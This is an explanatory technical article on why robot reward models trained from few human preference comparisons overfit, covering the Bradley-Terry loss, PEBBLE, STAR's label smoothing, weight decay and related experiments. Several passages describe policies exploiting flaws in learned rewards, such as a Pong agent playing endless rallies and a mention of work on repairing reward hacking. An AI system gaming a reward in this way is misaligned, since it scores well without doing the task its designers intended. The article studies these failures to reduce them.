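# Overfitting in robot reward models trained on few human comparisons

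## How does a robot learn a reward from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A rule called the policy chooses its actions, a reward function scores each moment of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but not for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, because engineers would have to turn "done properly" into a formula over sensor readings. A formula that is slightly off tends to produce a robot that scores well without doing the job.

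Preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgement instead of a reward formula. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score behaviour, and the robot's policy is then trained to maximise those scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this idea to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula, from about an hour of human feedback.

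The weakness of this method is that people can often judge only tens or hundreds of pairs for a task. A network fitted to so few comparisons can reproduce them almost perfectly but score other behaviour badly. How this happens depends on the details of training.

### The training loop

Training goes round a loop of five steps.

1. The robot acts. The current policy runs in its environment, usually a physics simulator, and the system stores every state and action.
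2. The system cuts short clips, also called segments, out of the stored behaviour and puts them together in pairs.
3. A rater watches both clips of a pair and picks the better one.
4. A learning algorithm fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's scores as if they came from the environment. Its behaviour changes, which yields new clips, and the loop starts again.

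In the third step, the rater may also call the pair a tie, which the system stores as half a vote for each clip. If the rater can't compare the two, the system drops the pair. Christiano and colleagues' contractors first read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared clips lasting one to two seconds each. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, used clips of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms.

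Because of the loop, the reward model's labels arrive in sessions rather than as one fixed dataset, and the early sessions can be tiny. In *SURF*, a method for learning more from a small number of labels, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated walker on 100 comparisons, collected ten at a time. The first reward model used to train the walker was therefore based on only ten comparisons. Later sessions can correct early mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

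The simplest way to choose pairs for the rater is to draw them at random. A common alternative is to train several reward models, draw a large batch of candidate pairs and send the rater those for which the models' predictions differ most. Lee and colleagues got better policies for a four-legged walking task this way than with random pairs, but Christiano and colleagues reported that it worsened performance on some of their tasks.

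### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

A rater never supplies a number, so the training needs a bridge from scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each state-action pair a score. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores over clip A and R(B) for the sum over clip B. The model then assumes that

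P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))].

In the second form, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the predicted chance that one beats the other. If clip A has a summed reward of 2.0 and clip B has 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73.

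Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice by means of the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[y · log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred to A)],

where y is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and 0.5 for a tie, and the logarithm is the natural one. If the rater chose A, the loss on the example pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. Had the rater chosen B, it would be −log 0.27, or 1.31. A model that gives both clips the same sum has a loss of 0.69 whatever the rater does, which is the score of a coin toss. The learning algorithm averages the loss over the comparisons and changes the network's weights to lower it. For the example pair with label A, it pushes up the scores of steps in A and pushes down those of steps in B.

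A label only partly determines the reward. If every step's score rises by the same constant, the sums of two equally long clips rise by the same amount and no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the policy used them. The label also applies to the whole clip and doesn't show which of the 50 or so steps made it better, so the network has to learn that from many pairs.

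The network is small by current standards. Park and colleagues used three layers of 256 units, trained three such networks separately as an ensemble, and applied a tanh function to each network's output to keep the score for every step between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues used the same design. Although each step's score is bounded, a 50-step clip's total can still lie anywhere from −50 to 50. The margin between two clips can therefore reach 100, and a margin of 10 is enough to give the higher-scoring clip a predicted probability above 0.9999 of being preferred.

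### The base method of many later papers

Most remedies for scarce labels build on the algorithm that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in *PEBBLE* (2021). An untrained policy moves more or less at random, and comparing two clips of random twitching provides very little information. The robot therefore explores before anyone labels its behaviour. It earns an artificial reward that grows with the distance between its current state and the nearest states it has already visited, which encourages varied behaviour. The policy then learns through soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, which means that it can reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. The on-policy algorithms of Christiano and colleagues learn only from fresh behaviour and need far more of it. Because the old experience carries scores from outdated reward models, *PEBBLE* rescores the entire buffer after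 every reward update. This keeps learning stable, but it also means that an error in the newest reward model immediately affects all the stored experience. When Lee and colleagues gave an on-policy method the same exploration phase and the same way of choosing pairs, *PEBBLE* still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on robot-arm tasks.

### Simulated tasks and scripted teachers

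Researchers test these methods mostly on a few public collections of simulated tasks. Meta-World contains 50 manipulation tasks, such as pressing a button, opening a window or sweeping an object into a target area, and researchers usually measure the share of attempts that succeed. The DeepMind Control Suite covers locomotion, and papers on preference learning typically use its walker, cheetah and four-legged robot. D4RL consists of recorded behaviour for offline learning, in which the policy trains on a fixed dataset and never acts in the environment to gather more.

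The simulated tasks come with a hand-written reward, called the true reward, which experimenters hide from the learner. They use it to score the finished policy and, in most experiments, to replace the human rater. A program called a scripted teacher adds up the true reward over each clip and prefers the clip with the larger sum. According to Lee and colleagues, experimenters do this because they can't look up a person's reward function to check what a policy has achieved, and because human raters are too slow for testing many algorithms. Experimenters can then divide the return of the preference-trained policy by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A ratio of 1 means that the two policies performed equally well.

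A teacher who never makes mistakes, called an oracle, is unrealistic. Lee and colleagues therefore defined five flawed teachers, each differing from the oracle in one property.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the true reward |
| Mistake | Labels like the oracle, then flips 10% of the labels |
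| Skip | Refuses the pair if neither clip earns enough true reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives late steps more weight, each step counting 0.9 times as much as the next |

The threshold for "close" depends on how good the policy is. *RIME* (2024), a study of noisy preference labels, uses this benchmark's definition, which sets the threshold at a tenth of the true reward that the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. If a policy averages 500 points in a 1,000-step episode, it averages 25 points over a 50-step clip, so the teacher calls any difference below 2.5 points a tie.

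The type of simulated teacher affects the results considerably. *PEBBLE* often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers produced better policies than the oracle did, even though they give fewer definite preferences. How closely any of these teachers matches a human rater would have to be tested separately.

### How many comparisons people can supply

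The number of comparisons used for training varies widely and has fallen over time. *PEBBLE* needed 2,500 to match a policy trained on the true reward in Meta-World's window-opening task. Park and colleagues did so with 400. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method aimed directly at overfitting, used 100 on the same task. Scripted teachers provided all these labels.

Experiments with people show why reward models need to learn from few comparisons. In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) asked online participants to compare videos of a simulated robot that had to pass through a group of people. Each participant judged 20 pairs in a session of about 25 minutes, which included a tutorial and a questionnaire, so it took 20 participants to collect 400 labels for each version of the method. Participants chose "none" 13.75% of the time, and those answers gave no preference.

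| Work | Tasks | Comparisons | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 | People |
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 350 to 1,400 | Scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues | Control Suite | 500 to 2,000 | Scripted teachers |
| Lee and colleagues | Meta-World | 10,000 to 20,000 | Scripted teachers |
| Park and colleagues | Control Suite | 50 to 1,000 | Scripted teacher |
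| Park and colleagues | Meta-World | 400 to 10,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Bai and colleagues | Control Suite, Meta-World | 100 to 4,000 | Scripted teacher |
| Holk and colleagues | Simulated social navigation | 400 per condition | People |

Christiano and colleagues' contractors were much quicker, taking three to five seconds per pair. At that pace, a single task takes 50 to 83 minutes with 1,000 comparisons and 17 to 28 hours with 20,000. At the pace of Holk and colleagues' study, including the tutorial and questionnaire, 1,000 comparisons would take about 21 hours of participants' time. Park and colleagues describe budgets of 100 or 1,000 comparisons as a few human minutes of work, which looks optimistic for 1,000.

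Raters have to be available repeatedly during training because the clips come from a policy that keeps changing, and a new task generally needs new labels. A person also can't score everything the robot does, because reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues made the method practical by asking people about less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment and using a reward model to estimate the reward for the rest.

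### What overfitting means here

A reward model overfits when it fits the labelled comparisons much better than it fits new comparisons from the same rater and the same kind of clips. Measuring this requires labels that the model never trains on. Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction 1/e, about 37%, as a validation set for each of their reward models. They then adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. By that standard, a training loss of 0.20 with a validation loss of 0.28 is acceptable, while a training loss of 0.02 with a validation loss of 0.60 clearly shows overfitting. When labels are scarce, holding out this many is a serious drawback, because only 63 of every 100 comparisons are left for training.

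Three other faults can produce an equally bad policy, and distinguishing them from overfitting requires separate tests. With rater error, the labels themselves are wrong, so even a model that predicts new labels perfectly learns the wrong reward. With missing coverage, the policy reaches behaviour unlike anything in the labelled clips, so a low loss on new comparisons from the same source as the training data doesn't guarantee accurate rewards for that behaviour. With exploitation, optimising the policy for high scores leads it to behaviour that the reward model overrates.

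Overfitting and exploitation often occur together. Bai and colleagues treat them as separate problems, applying one remedy to the reward model's loss and another to the policy's training. They also argue that exploitation aggravates overfitting, because the policy's estimates of future reward tend to be too high and build on the reward model's existing errors.

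## Why does a reward model overfit when it has only hundreds of labels?

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training examples, and a small set of examples may not be enough to determine which setting is right. Preference labels leave much undetermined because each one carries little information and applies to a whole clip, and a set of labels often covers less behaviour than its size suggests. The robot's behaviour also changes during training, so early labels may be of little use for judging what it does later.

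### One bit against 143,000 weights

A choice between two clips has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information. Allowing ties raises the limit to about 1.6 bits. A label usually provides less. If earlier labels already make one answer 90% likely, the rater's choice adds only 0.47 bits on average. For this reason, *PEBBLE* by default shows raters the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. Even if every answer provided a full bit, 100 comparisons would yield 100 bits, about what a text file uses to store a 12-letter word.

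The network that has to learn from these bits is far larger. For a Meta-World task, take an input of 43 numbers, of which 39 describe the scene and 4 give the arm's action. With three hidden layers of 256 units, and counting one constant (a bias) per unit, the network has the following weights:

- first hidden layer: 43 × 256 + 256 = 11,264
- second hidden layer: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
- third hidden layer: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
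- output: 256 + 1 = 257

The total is 143,105 weights, or more than 1,400 for each of 100 labels. The exact input size barely changes this total, because each additional input adds only 256 weights. An ensemble of three such networks has about 429,000 weights, all fitted to the same small pool of comparisons.

A large network doesn't have to overfit, though. Networks with many more weights than examples often predict well, partly because training tends to favour smooth functions, and a simple reward needs few examples. With 700 human labels, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots nearly as well as with the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than with the true reward. The true rewards in those tasks were at most quadratic functions of the robot's measurements. Their reward network was also small, with two layers of 64 units, and would have only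 about 7,000 weights for the 43-number input above.

A more direct test is to vary the size of the network, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using several simulated tasks with synthetic labels. With 780 comparisons, larger reward networks led to worse policies, and accuracy on held-out comparisons tended to fall too. Performance improved steadily with network size in only one case, a task in which a robot arm feeds a person, trained on 52,326 comparisons. On a simpler reaching task with the same number of comparisons, a moderate increase in size helped, but a further increase made performance worse than with the smallest network. Excess capacity is therefore a problem when labels are few, although the ratio of weights to labels can't predict how large the problem will be.

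*RENEW* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons it takes to match direct measurements, although it tested world models, which predict an environment's next state, rather than reward models. A program compared pairs of predictions and preferred the one closer to the true next state. A world model trained only on these comparisons needed about a million of them to match the error achieved with 1,000 directly observed transitions. The environments were small and the labels had no mistakes, so the most likely reason for the difference is that each comparison carries little information.

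But more information per label doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues also tried an oracle that reported the true total reward of each clip, which contains far more than one bit. On the robot tasks, a model trained to predict these totals did much worse than one trained on comparisons. They attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. A comparison discards the scale, which makes the network's problem easier.

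### One label for every step of a clip

Suppose that a robot arm raises its gripper in the first step of a two-step clip and presses a button in the second. In the other clip it rests for both steps, and the model scores resting at 0. The rater prefers the clip with the button press. Three rewards that explain this choice equally well are:

| What the reward credits | Raising the gripper | Pressing the button | Sum | Predicted chance of the rater's choice |
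|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pressing only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |

All three have a loss of 0.31 on the label, as does any other pair of scores that adds up to 1, such as 10 and −9. But a policy that maximises the reward for pressing learns the task, while one that maximises the reward for raising can get a perfect score without touching the button.

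The training algorithm cannot distinguish these rewards using this label alone. The derivative of the loss with respect to a step's score is −(1 − P) for every step in the preferred clip, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. At P = 0.73, the derivative is −0.27 for both raising and pressing, so an update pushes their scores up equally. How the network divides credit between them therefore depends on its initial weights and on how it treats similar steps elsewhere in the data.

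One more comparison can identify the correct reward. Suppose the rater compares a clip in which the gripper rises in both steps with a clip of it resting. If only the button counts, the rater should call it a tie. The loss on that label is 0.69 for the reward that credits pressing, 0.81 for the one that credits both and 1.13 for the one that credits raising, so training now favours the correct reward. One extra label is enough here because the example contains so few kinds of step, whereas an ordinary pair of 50-step clips has 100 step scores and only one label.

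The network can't set those 100 scores independently, since the same weights score every state and similar states tend to get similar scores. Learning from a few hundred labels is possible only because of this constraint, but it doesn't help when two things always happen together in the clips. If the gripper is always high just before the robot presses the button, no number of such clips will separate height from pressing. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that sparse binary labels make a reward model especially prone to learning such coincidences, some of which persist even in large datasets.

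Shorter clips would make credit easier to assign, but the model would learn less from each comparison. When Christiano and colleagues cut clips to a single step, performance fell sharply, and they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results. *PEBBLE* also worked better with longer clips than with single steps on the four-legged robot. A longer clip gives the rater more context and the model more behaviour to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. As a compromise, the researchers chose the shortest length at which this was true.

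### Comparisons that share clips

A label count can also overstate how much behaviour a rater has judged. A set of n recorded runs, or trajectories, contains n(n − 1)/2 different pairs. Tien and colleagues built their training sets by comparing every trajectory with every other one. Their smallest set had only 40 trajectories but 780 comparisons, and their largest had about eight times as many trajectories but 67 times as many comparisons.

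If the labels come from a program that always prefers the higher true reward, they contain nothing beyond the ranking of the trajectories. There are n! possible rankings of n trajectories, so the labels together provide at most log₂(n!) bits:

| Trajectories | Comparisons | Maximum information in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | 159 bits |
| 120 | 7,140 | 660 bits |
| 324 | 52,326 | 2,240 bits |

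In the smallest set, each label provides an average of 0.2 bits of information. Most of the answers follow from others, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Binary insertion, a standard sorting method, needs at most 177 comparisons to rank 40 items, so about 600 of the 780 labels add nothing. Repetition is more useful with human raters, who make mistakes, because several comparisons involving the same clip can offset a wrong one, but it still doesn't show the network any new behaviour.

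Online methods usually draw fresh clips for each session and don't compare every possible pair, so exact repetition is less common, but near-repetition remains. A hundred comparisons of 50-step clips contain up to 10,000 state-action pairs but far fewer distinct situations, although the exact number is unknown. Neighbouring steps in a clip are a fraction of a second apart and almost identical, and all the clips from one session may show the same policy making the same movements.

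Shared clips also distort the measurement of overfitting. If an experimenter forms all the pairs first and then sets some aside at random, the held-out pairs contain clips the model was trained on. The model can do well on these pairs by memorizing which clips usually won. Tien and colleagues avoided this by using separate trajectories for training, validation and testing.

### Labels for outdated behaviour

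In online training, the first clips come from a policy that has learned little or nothing. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons, 175 of a budget of 700, from an untrained policy. They then lowered the labelling rate to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. The schedule was a compromise between providing a usable reward from the beginning and saving labels for new states the policy reached later.

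The labels can run out long before the policy stops changing. In an experiment with five volunteers, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used 400 comparisons for Meta-World's window-opening task, collecting 20 every 10,000 steps until step 200,000. If the policy found a new way of moving after that, no rater would judge it.

To test how much timing matters, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. Their robots then did poorly with the same 700 synthetic labels. The clearest example came from the video game Pong, where the reward model learned that losing points is bad but not that scoring them is good, and the policy sometimes played endless, repetitive rallies. This partial version of the true reward was adequate for early play, and its errors mattered only once the policy had improved enough to reach situations that the labels didn't cover.

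Failures like this are at least partly due to missing coverage rather than overfitting. With few labels the two problems reinforce each other, because a network that has fitted chance patterns in a small, outdated sample is even less likely to extrapolate correctly. The exploration phase in *PEBBLE* makes the first clips more varied, but they still can't show skilled behaviour the robot hasn't yet learned.

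A learned reward can also be worse for training new policies when the original policy trains for too long between rounds of labelling. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons spread over 50 rounds. They kept the number of labels constant but varied how long the policy trained between rounds, for a total of one to eight million steps. Policies that trained longer performed better. The researchers then froze the learned rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch, with ten reward models for each setting and five new policies for each model. The new policies performed worst when trained with the rewards that had produced the best original policies.

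In an eight-million-step run, the policy soon became competent, so most of the labelled clips showed high-reward behaviour. In a one-million-step run, the clips were spread more evenly from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run overfitted to the high-reward clips and gave poor guidance to a policy that was just starting out. They rightly call this a hypothesis, because they do not report a gap between training and held-out accuracy that would distinguish overfitting from missing coverage. They also found no comparable effect of longer training in a small grid world.

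*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) later reported more encouraging results on reusing rewards. The method starts with a flawed reward and corrects it with preferences. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new policies trained on the corrected rewards reached near-optimal performance. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than were used during reward learning. These aren't robot tasks, and the labels have less to determine when the starting reward is mostly right.

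### What a model learned from 100 human labels

An overfitted reward is directly visible if the environment is small enough to draw. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) used a simulated maze in which an agent moves up, down, left or right by 2% of the maze's width at a time. They recorded 100 random trajectories of 20 steps, starting from random positions, and collected 200 human preferences between pairs of these trajectories. They trained one reward model on 100 of these labels and another on all 200, using the method of Christiano and colleagues.

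A heatmap of the maze showed that the 100-label model gave high reward for moving down near the agent's starting position and distributed reward poorly elsewhere. Its policy learned only to move down. Yet the model predicted 79.8% of the test comparisons correctly, which on its own might have looked like a reasonable start.

Ward and colleagues also tested a way to extend the labels. They grouped trajectories that stayed close together at every step, ranked the groups by the human choices between their members, and used the ranking to label 4,115 pairs. They measured distance to the goal, scaled from 0 to 1, after 15 minutes of policy training.

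| Reward | Training comparisons | Test accuracy | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | None | Not applicable | 0.646 |
| Human labels | 100 | 79.8% | 0.969 |
| Human labels | 200 | 89.6% | 0.926 |
| 100 human labels, extended | 4,115 | 84.7% | 0.689 |
| Synthetic labels | 4,115 | 89.5% | 0.841 |

Doubling the number of human labels halved the share of wrong predictions but barely brought the agent closer to the goal. The researchers point out that distance is a crude measure in a maze, since the right path may lead away from the goal for a while, so they also judged whether the agent moved meaningfully through the maze.

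Ward and colleagues say that the 100-label model overfits, but they give no training accuracy, so we don't know by how much. The extended labels are better evidence of overfitting. They came from the same 100 trajectories and the same 100 human answers, yet they produced a more sensible heatmap and a much better policy. The recorded behaviour was therefore varied enough to support a better reward, and missing coverage can't be the whole explanation. However, the experiment was small, with three policy runs per reward model, and it used a point in a maze instead of a robot.

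Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on a simulated robot arm in *FLoRA*. They adjusted a reward model that could already train the arm to close a drawer, using 200 synthetic preferences for closing it from the right. On a map of states and actions, the adjusted model gave high reward only in a narrow region, and rewards elsewhere that had been correct became much less accurate. A policy trained on this model learned to put avoiding the left side of the drawer ahead of closing it, and might, for example, push the table from the right. The 200 labels concerned only the style of the movement, and fitting them overwrote much of what the model had learned about the task.

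### Training and held-out accuracy as the budget grows

The most direct evidence of overfitting would be a curve of training and held-out accuracy against the number of labels, but such curves seem to be rare for robot reward models. Tien and colleagues come closest, with results for three numbers of labels and a test set of 1,770 comparisons between 60 new trajectories. Their tasks include the reaching and feeding tasks, a robot that scratches a person's itch, and a lunar lander. Each table cell gives training accuracy followed by test accuracy.

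| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 95.5% / 93.9% | 95.7% / 96.2% | 95.4% / 96.6% |
| Feeding | 97.6% / 89.1% | 97.9% / 96.0% | 98.7% / 97.6% |
| Itch scratching | 97.4% / 86.9% | 96.7% / 91.8% | 95.4% / 92.8% |
| Lunar lander | 96.7% / 92.1% | 94.7% / 93.7% | 94.0% / 94.3% |

With 780 comparisons, test accuracy is 8.5 percentage points below training accuracy for feeding and 10.5 points below for itch scratching. With 52,326, the gaps are 1.1 and 2.6 points. Training accuracy also falls slightly for itch scratching and the lunar lander as the data grow, as we would expect if the network had been memorising part of the smallest set. When there are too many comparisons to memorise, the network has to rely more on patterns that also hold in new trajectories.

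A number of comparisons that is ample for one task can be much too small for another, even with the same network. The reaching reward depends on little more than the distance to a target and the effort of moving, and its gap between training and validation accuracy is only 1.6 points at 780 comparisons. Itch scratching requires the right combination of contact, movement and force, and it has the largest gap at every number of comparisons. On HalfCheetah, whose true reward depends mostly on forward speed, the model fitted all 780 training comparisons and still predicted 97.1% of the validation comparisons correctly.

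These figures probably understate the overfitting in a typical experiment with few labels. Tien and colleagues penalised large weights and stopped training when the validation loss no longer improved. Their network was small, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Their trajectories ranged from expert to random behaviour, so many pairs were easy to judge, whereas someone rating clips during policy training often has to compare two similar ones from the same policy. Also, 780 comparisons is nearly eight times the 100 that recent methods are designed to work with. Closing the gap didn't guarantee a good policy either, because even the models trained on the largest dataset had learned spurious features.

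Recent papers tend not to measure how a reward model's accuracy changes with the number of labels. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses how strongly a rater prefers a clip, reports reward-model accuracy in a synthetic control experiment, but only with 4,000 training and 1,000 validation comparisons. Accuracy differed little between the methods it compared. *RENEW* plots validation error against the number of labels, but for its world model.

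*OPRIDE* (2026), an offline method, performed well with just ten comparisons on most of its Meta-World and maze-navigation tasks, while competing methods needed several times as many. Its performance improved further with more comparisons. The gain came largely from choosing better pairs, since choosing them by disagreement between models was hardly better than choosing at random. A fixed dataset limits the behaviours that a policy has to choose between, so a few well-chosen comparisons may be enough to identify the better ones, even though ten labels can't determine 143,000 weights.

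## Can the training loss be changed so that the model overfits less?

The Bradley-Terry loss itself is partly responsible for overfitting. If a network can fit all its comparisons perfectly, no finite reward minimises this loss, so training keeps making the model more confident even after it predicts every label correctly. Researchers counter this by penalising large weights, stopping training early or changing the labels.

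### Why the standard loss never settles

Write m for the margin, the summed reward of the preferred clip minus that of the rejected one. For a pair with a definite preference, the cross-entropy loss reduces to

loss = log(1 + exp(−m)).

Increasing the margin m always lowers the loss, because the slope of the loss, −1 / (1 + exp(m)), is negative at every margin. The loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Bai and colleagues call the objective ill-posed because no finite margin minimizes it.

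In practice, margins stay finite because the tanh outputs bound them and the loss's slope becomes tiny at large margins. But a margin of 10 already implies near-certainty, which a few hundred labels can't justify. If a new label contradicts that prediction, the loss on that label is 10.0.

Overconfidence probably does more harm through how the network enlarges its margins than through their size alone. Doubling every score doubles every margin but leaves the ranking of behaviours the same, and rescaling the rewards before policy training undoes the change. The loss is steepest for the pairs with the smallest margins, so once the network ranks the easy pairs correctly, most of the training signal comes from close calls, mistaken labels and clips with unusual details. A large network can adjust its reward function to fit each of these pairs, which makes the reward erratic for behaviour in between.

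### Weight decay and early stopping

The oldest remedy in this field is L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a reward model has a single weight w, and some measurement is one unit higher for the preferred clip than for the rejected one, so the margin equals w. With a penalty of 0.01 · w², the total loss is lowest at w = 2.8. Beyond that point, the penalty rises faster than the preference loss falls.

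The right strength for the penalty depends on the task and the number of labels. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted it during training to keep the ratio of validation loss to training loss within a fixed range. The penalty needs to be stronger when the ratio is above that range and weaker when the ratio is close to 1, because at that point the penalty may be preventing the model from learning what the labels contain. On some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

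Early stopping uses the same validation labels to decide when to end training. Margins start near zero and grow during training, so stopping when the validation loss no longer improves also limits their size. A fixed limit on the number of updates is cruder but needs no validation set.

With very few labels, the validation set is too small to guide these choices well. If 37 of 100 comparisons are held out, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points, so an apparent difference between two penalty strengths can easily be due to chance. Holding out comparisons also leaves fewer for training, but each model in Christiano and colleagues' ensemble had its own validation set, so a label withheld from one model could still train another.

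### Smoothing the labels

*STAR* limits the margin without a validation set. Its method, which Bai and colleagues call preference margin regularisation, is a form of label smoothing, a standard technique in image classification. The usual label gives the chosen clip a probability of 1 and the other clip 0. Smoothing changes these to 1 − ε and ε, where ε is a small number, and leaves ties at 0.5 each. With P as the predicted probability of the rater's choice, the loss becomes

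loss = −(1 − ε) · log P − ε · log(1 − P) = log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε · m.

The second form shows that smoothing adds a charge of ε for every unit of margin. The slope of the new loss is P − (1 − ε), which is zero when P equals 1 − ε. Since P / (1 − P) equals exp(m), the best margin is

m = log((1 − ε) / ε).

This gives 4.6 for ε = 0.01, 2.9 for ε = 0.05 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. *STAR* uses ε = 0.05 by default, and the table compares the two losses at that value.

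| Margin | Standard loss | Smoothed loss, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

A model that already has a margin of 5 on a pair now lowers its loss by reducing the margin. The limit is a target, so individual pairs can still exceed it. A margin of 2.94 over 50 steps is an average difference of only 0.06 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

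Christiano and colleagues had earlier made a related change to allow for human error. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer between 0.05 and 0.95. The loss on a single label therefore can't exceed 3.0, so a few mistaken answers can't dominate training. Unlike with smoothing, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though by less and less.

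### How reward errors inflate action values

The second part of *STAR* changes how the policy learns from the reward. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic estimate an action value, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They train this estimate towards

r(s, a) + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where r is the learned reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount, often 0.99, that makes later rewards count slightly less. Errors in the reward therefore accumulate. If the reward model overrates every step by 0.1, the action value can end up too high by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99), or 10.

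The policy makes this worse because it favors actions with high estimated values, including actions whose values are overestimated. The next updates then spread these errors to earlier states. The risk is greatest for actions the robot has never tried in a given state, since the network extrapolates their values.

Bai and colleagues train a second, more cautious action-value network using only the state-action pairs in the replay buffer, and penalise the policy for departing from the actions this network rates highly. For environments with finitely many states and actions, they prove that a version of the cautious estimate converges to at most the ordinary optimal value, and to exactly that value if the data include every state-action pair. However, the proof takes the learned reward as given, so if the reward model overrates an action already in the buffer, the cautious estimate contains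 the same error.

On Cheetah Run, where a simulated robot has to run forward, Bai and colleagues compared the average estimated value of 10,000 states with the true discounted return of the current policy. The estimates were too high by 32% with *SURF*, 25% with *Meta-Reward-Net* (an earlier method for learning from few labels) and 7% with *STAR*. These percentages come from a single task and are hard to interpret exactly, because a reward learned from preferences has no natural zero or unit, and smoothing tends to shrink the rewards and therefore the estimated values.

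### Results and ablations

Bai and colleagues tested *STAR* online on three Control Suite tasks and three Meta-World tasks, with five runs per task and a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. They used 100 labels for Cheetah Run, Button Press and Window Open, 200 for Walker Walk, 1,000 for Quadruped Walk and 4,000 for Sweep Into. All the preference-based methods used the same exploration phase and rule for choosing pairs, and each used three reward models. The table gives average scores divided by those of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward.

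| Method | Control Suite | Meta-World | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PEBBLE* | 0.704 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| *Meta-Reward-Net* | 0.781 | 0.614 | 0.698 |
| *STAR* | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.941 |

*STAR*'s average is 34.8% higher than that of *Meta-Reward-Net*, the next best method, while *SURF* scored 0.430. The Meta-World score of 1.000 doesn't mean every attempt succeeded. With only five runs per task, the averages are less certain than three decimal places suggest. The shaded bands on the learning curves are 78% confidence intervals, and the more usual 95% intervals would be considerably wider.

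An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, shows more clearly how much smoothing helps. Cheetah Run is scored by its return, and the other two tasks by the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Labels | Full method | No smoothing | No policy regularisation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window Open | 100 | 65.0 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 10.0 |
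| Sweep Into | 4,000 | 81.2 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 41.6 |

Smoothing and policy regularisation both help on every task, but removing policy regularisation always reduces performance more. On Window Open, smoothing alone raises success from 10.0% to 41.2%, and policy regularisation alone raises it to 50.0%. The overall gain over earlier methods therefore does not measure how well smoothing prevents overfitting. The ablation results are averages given without their spread, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

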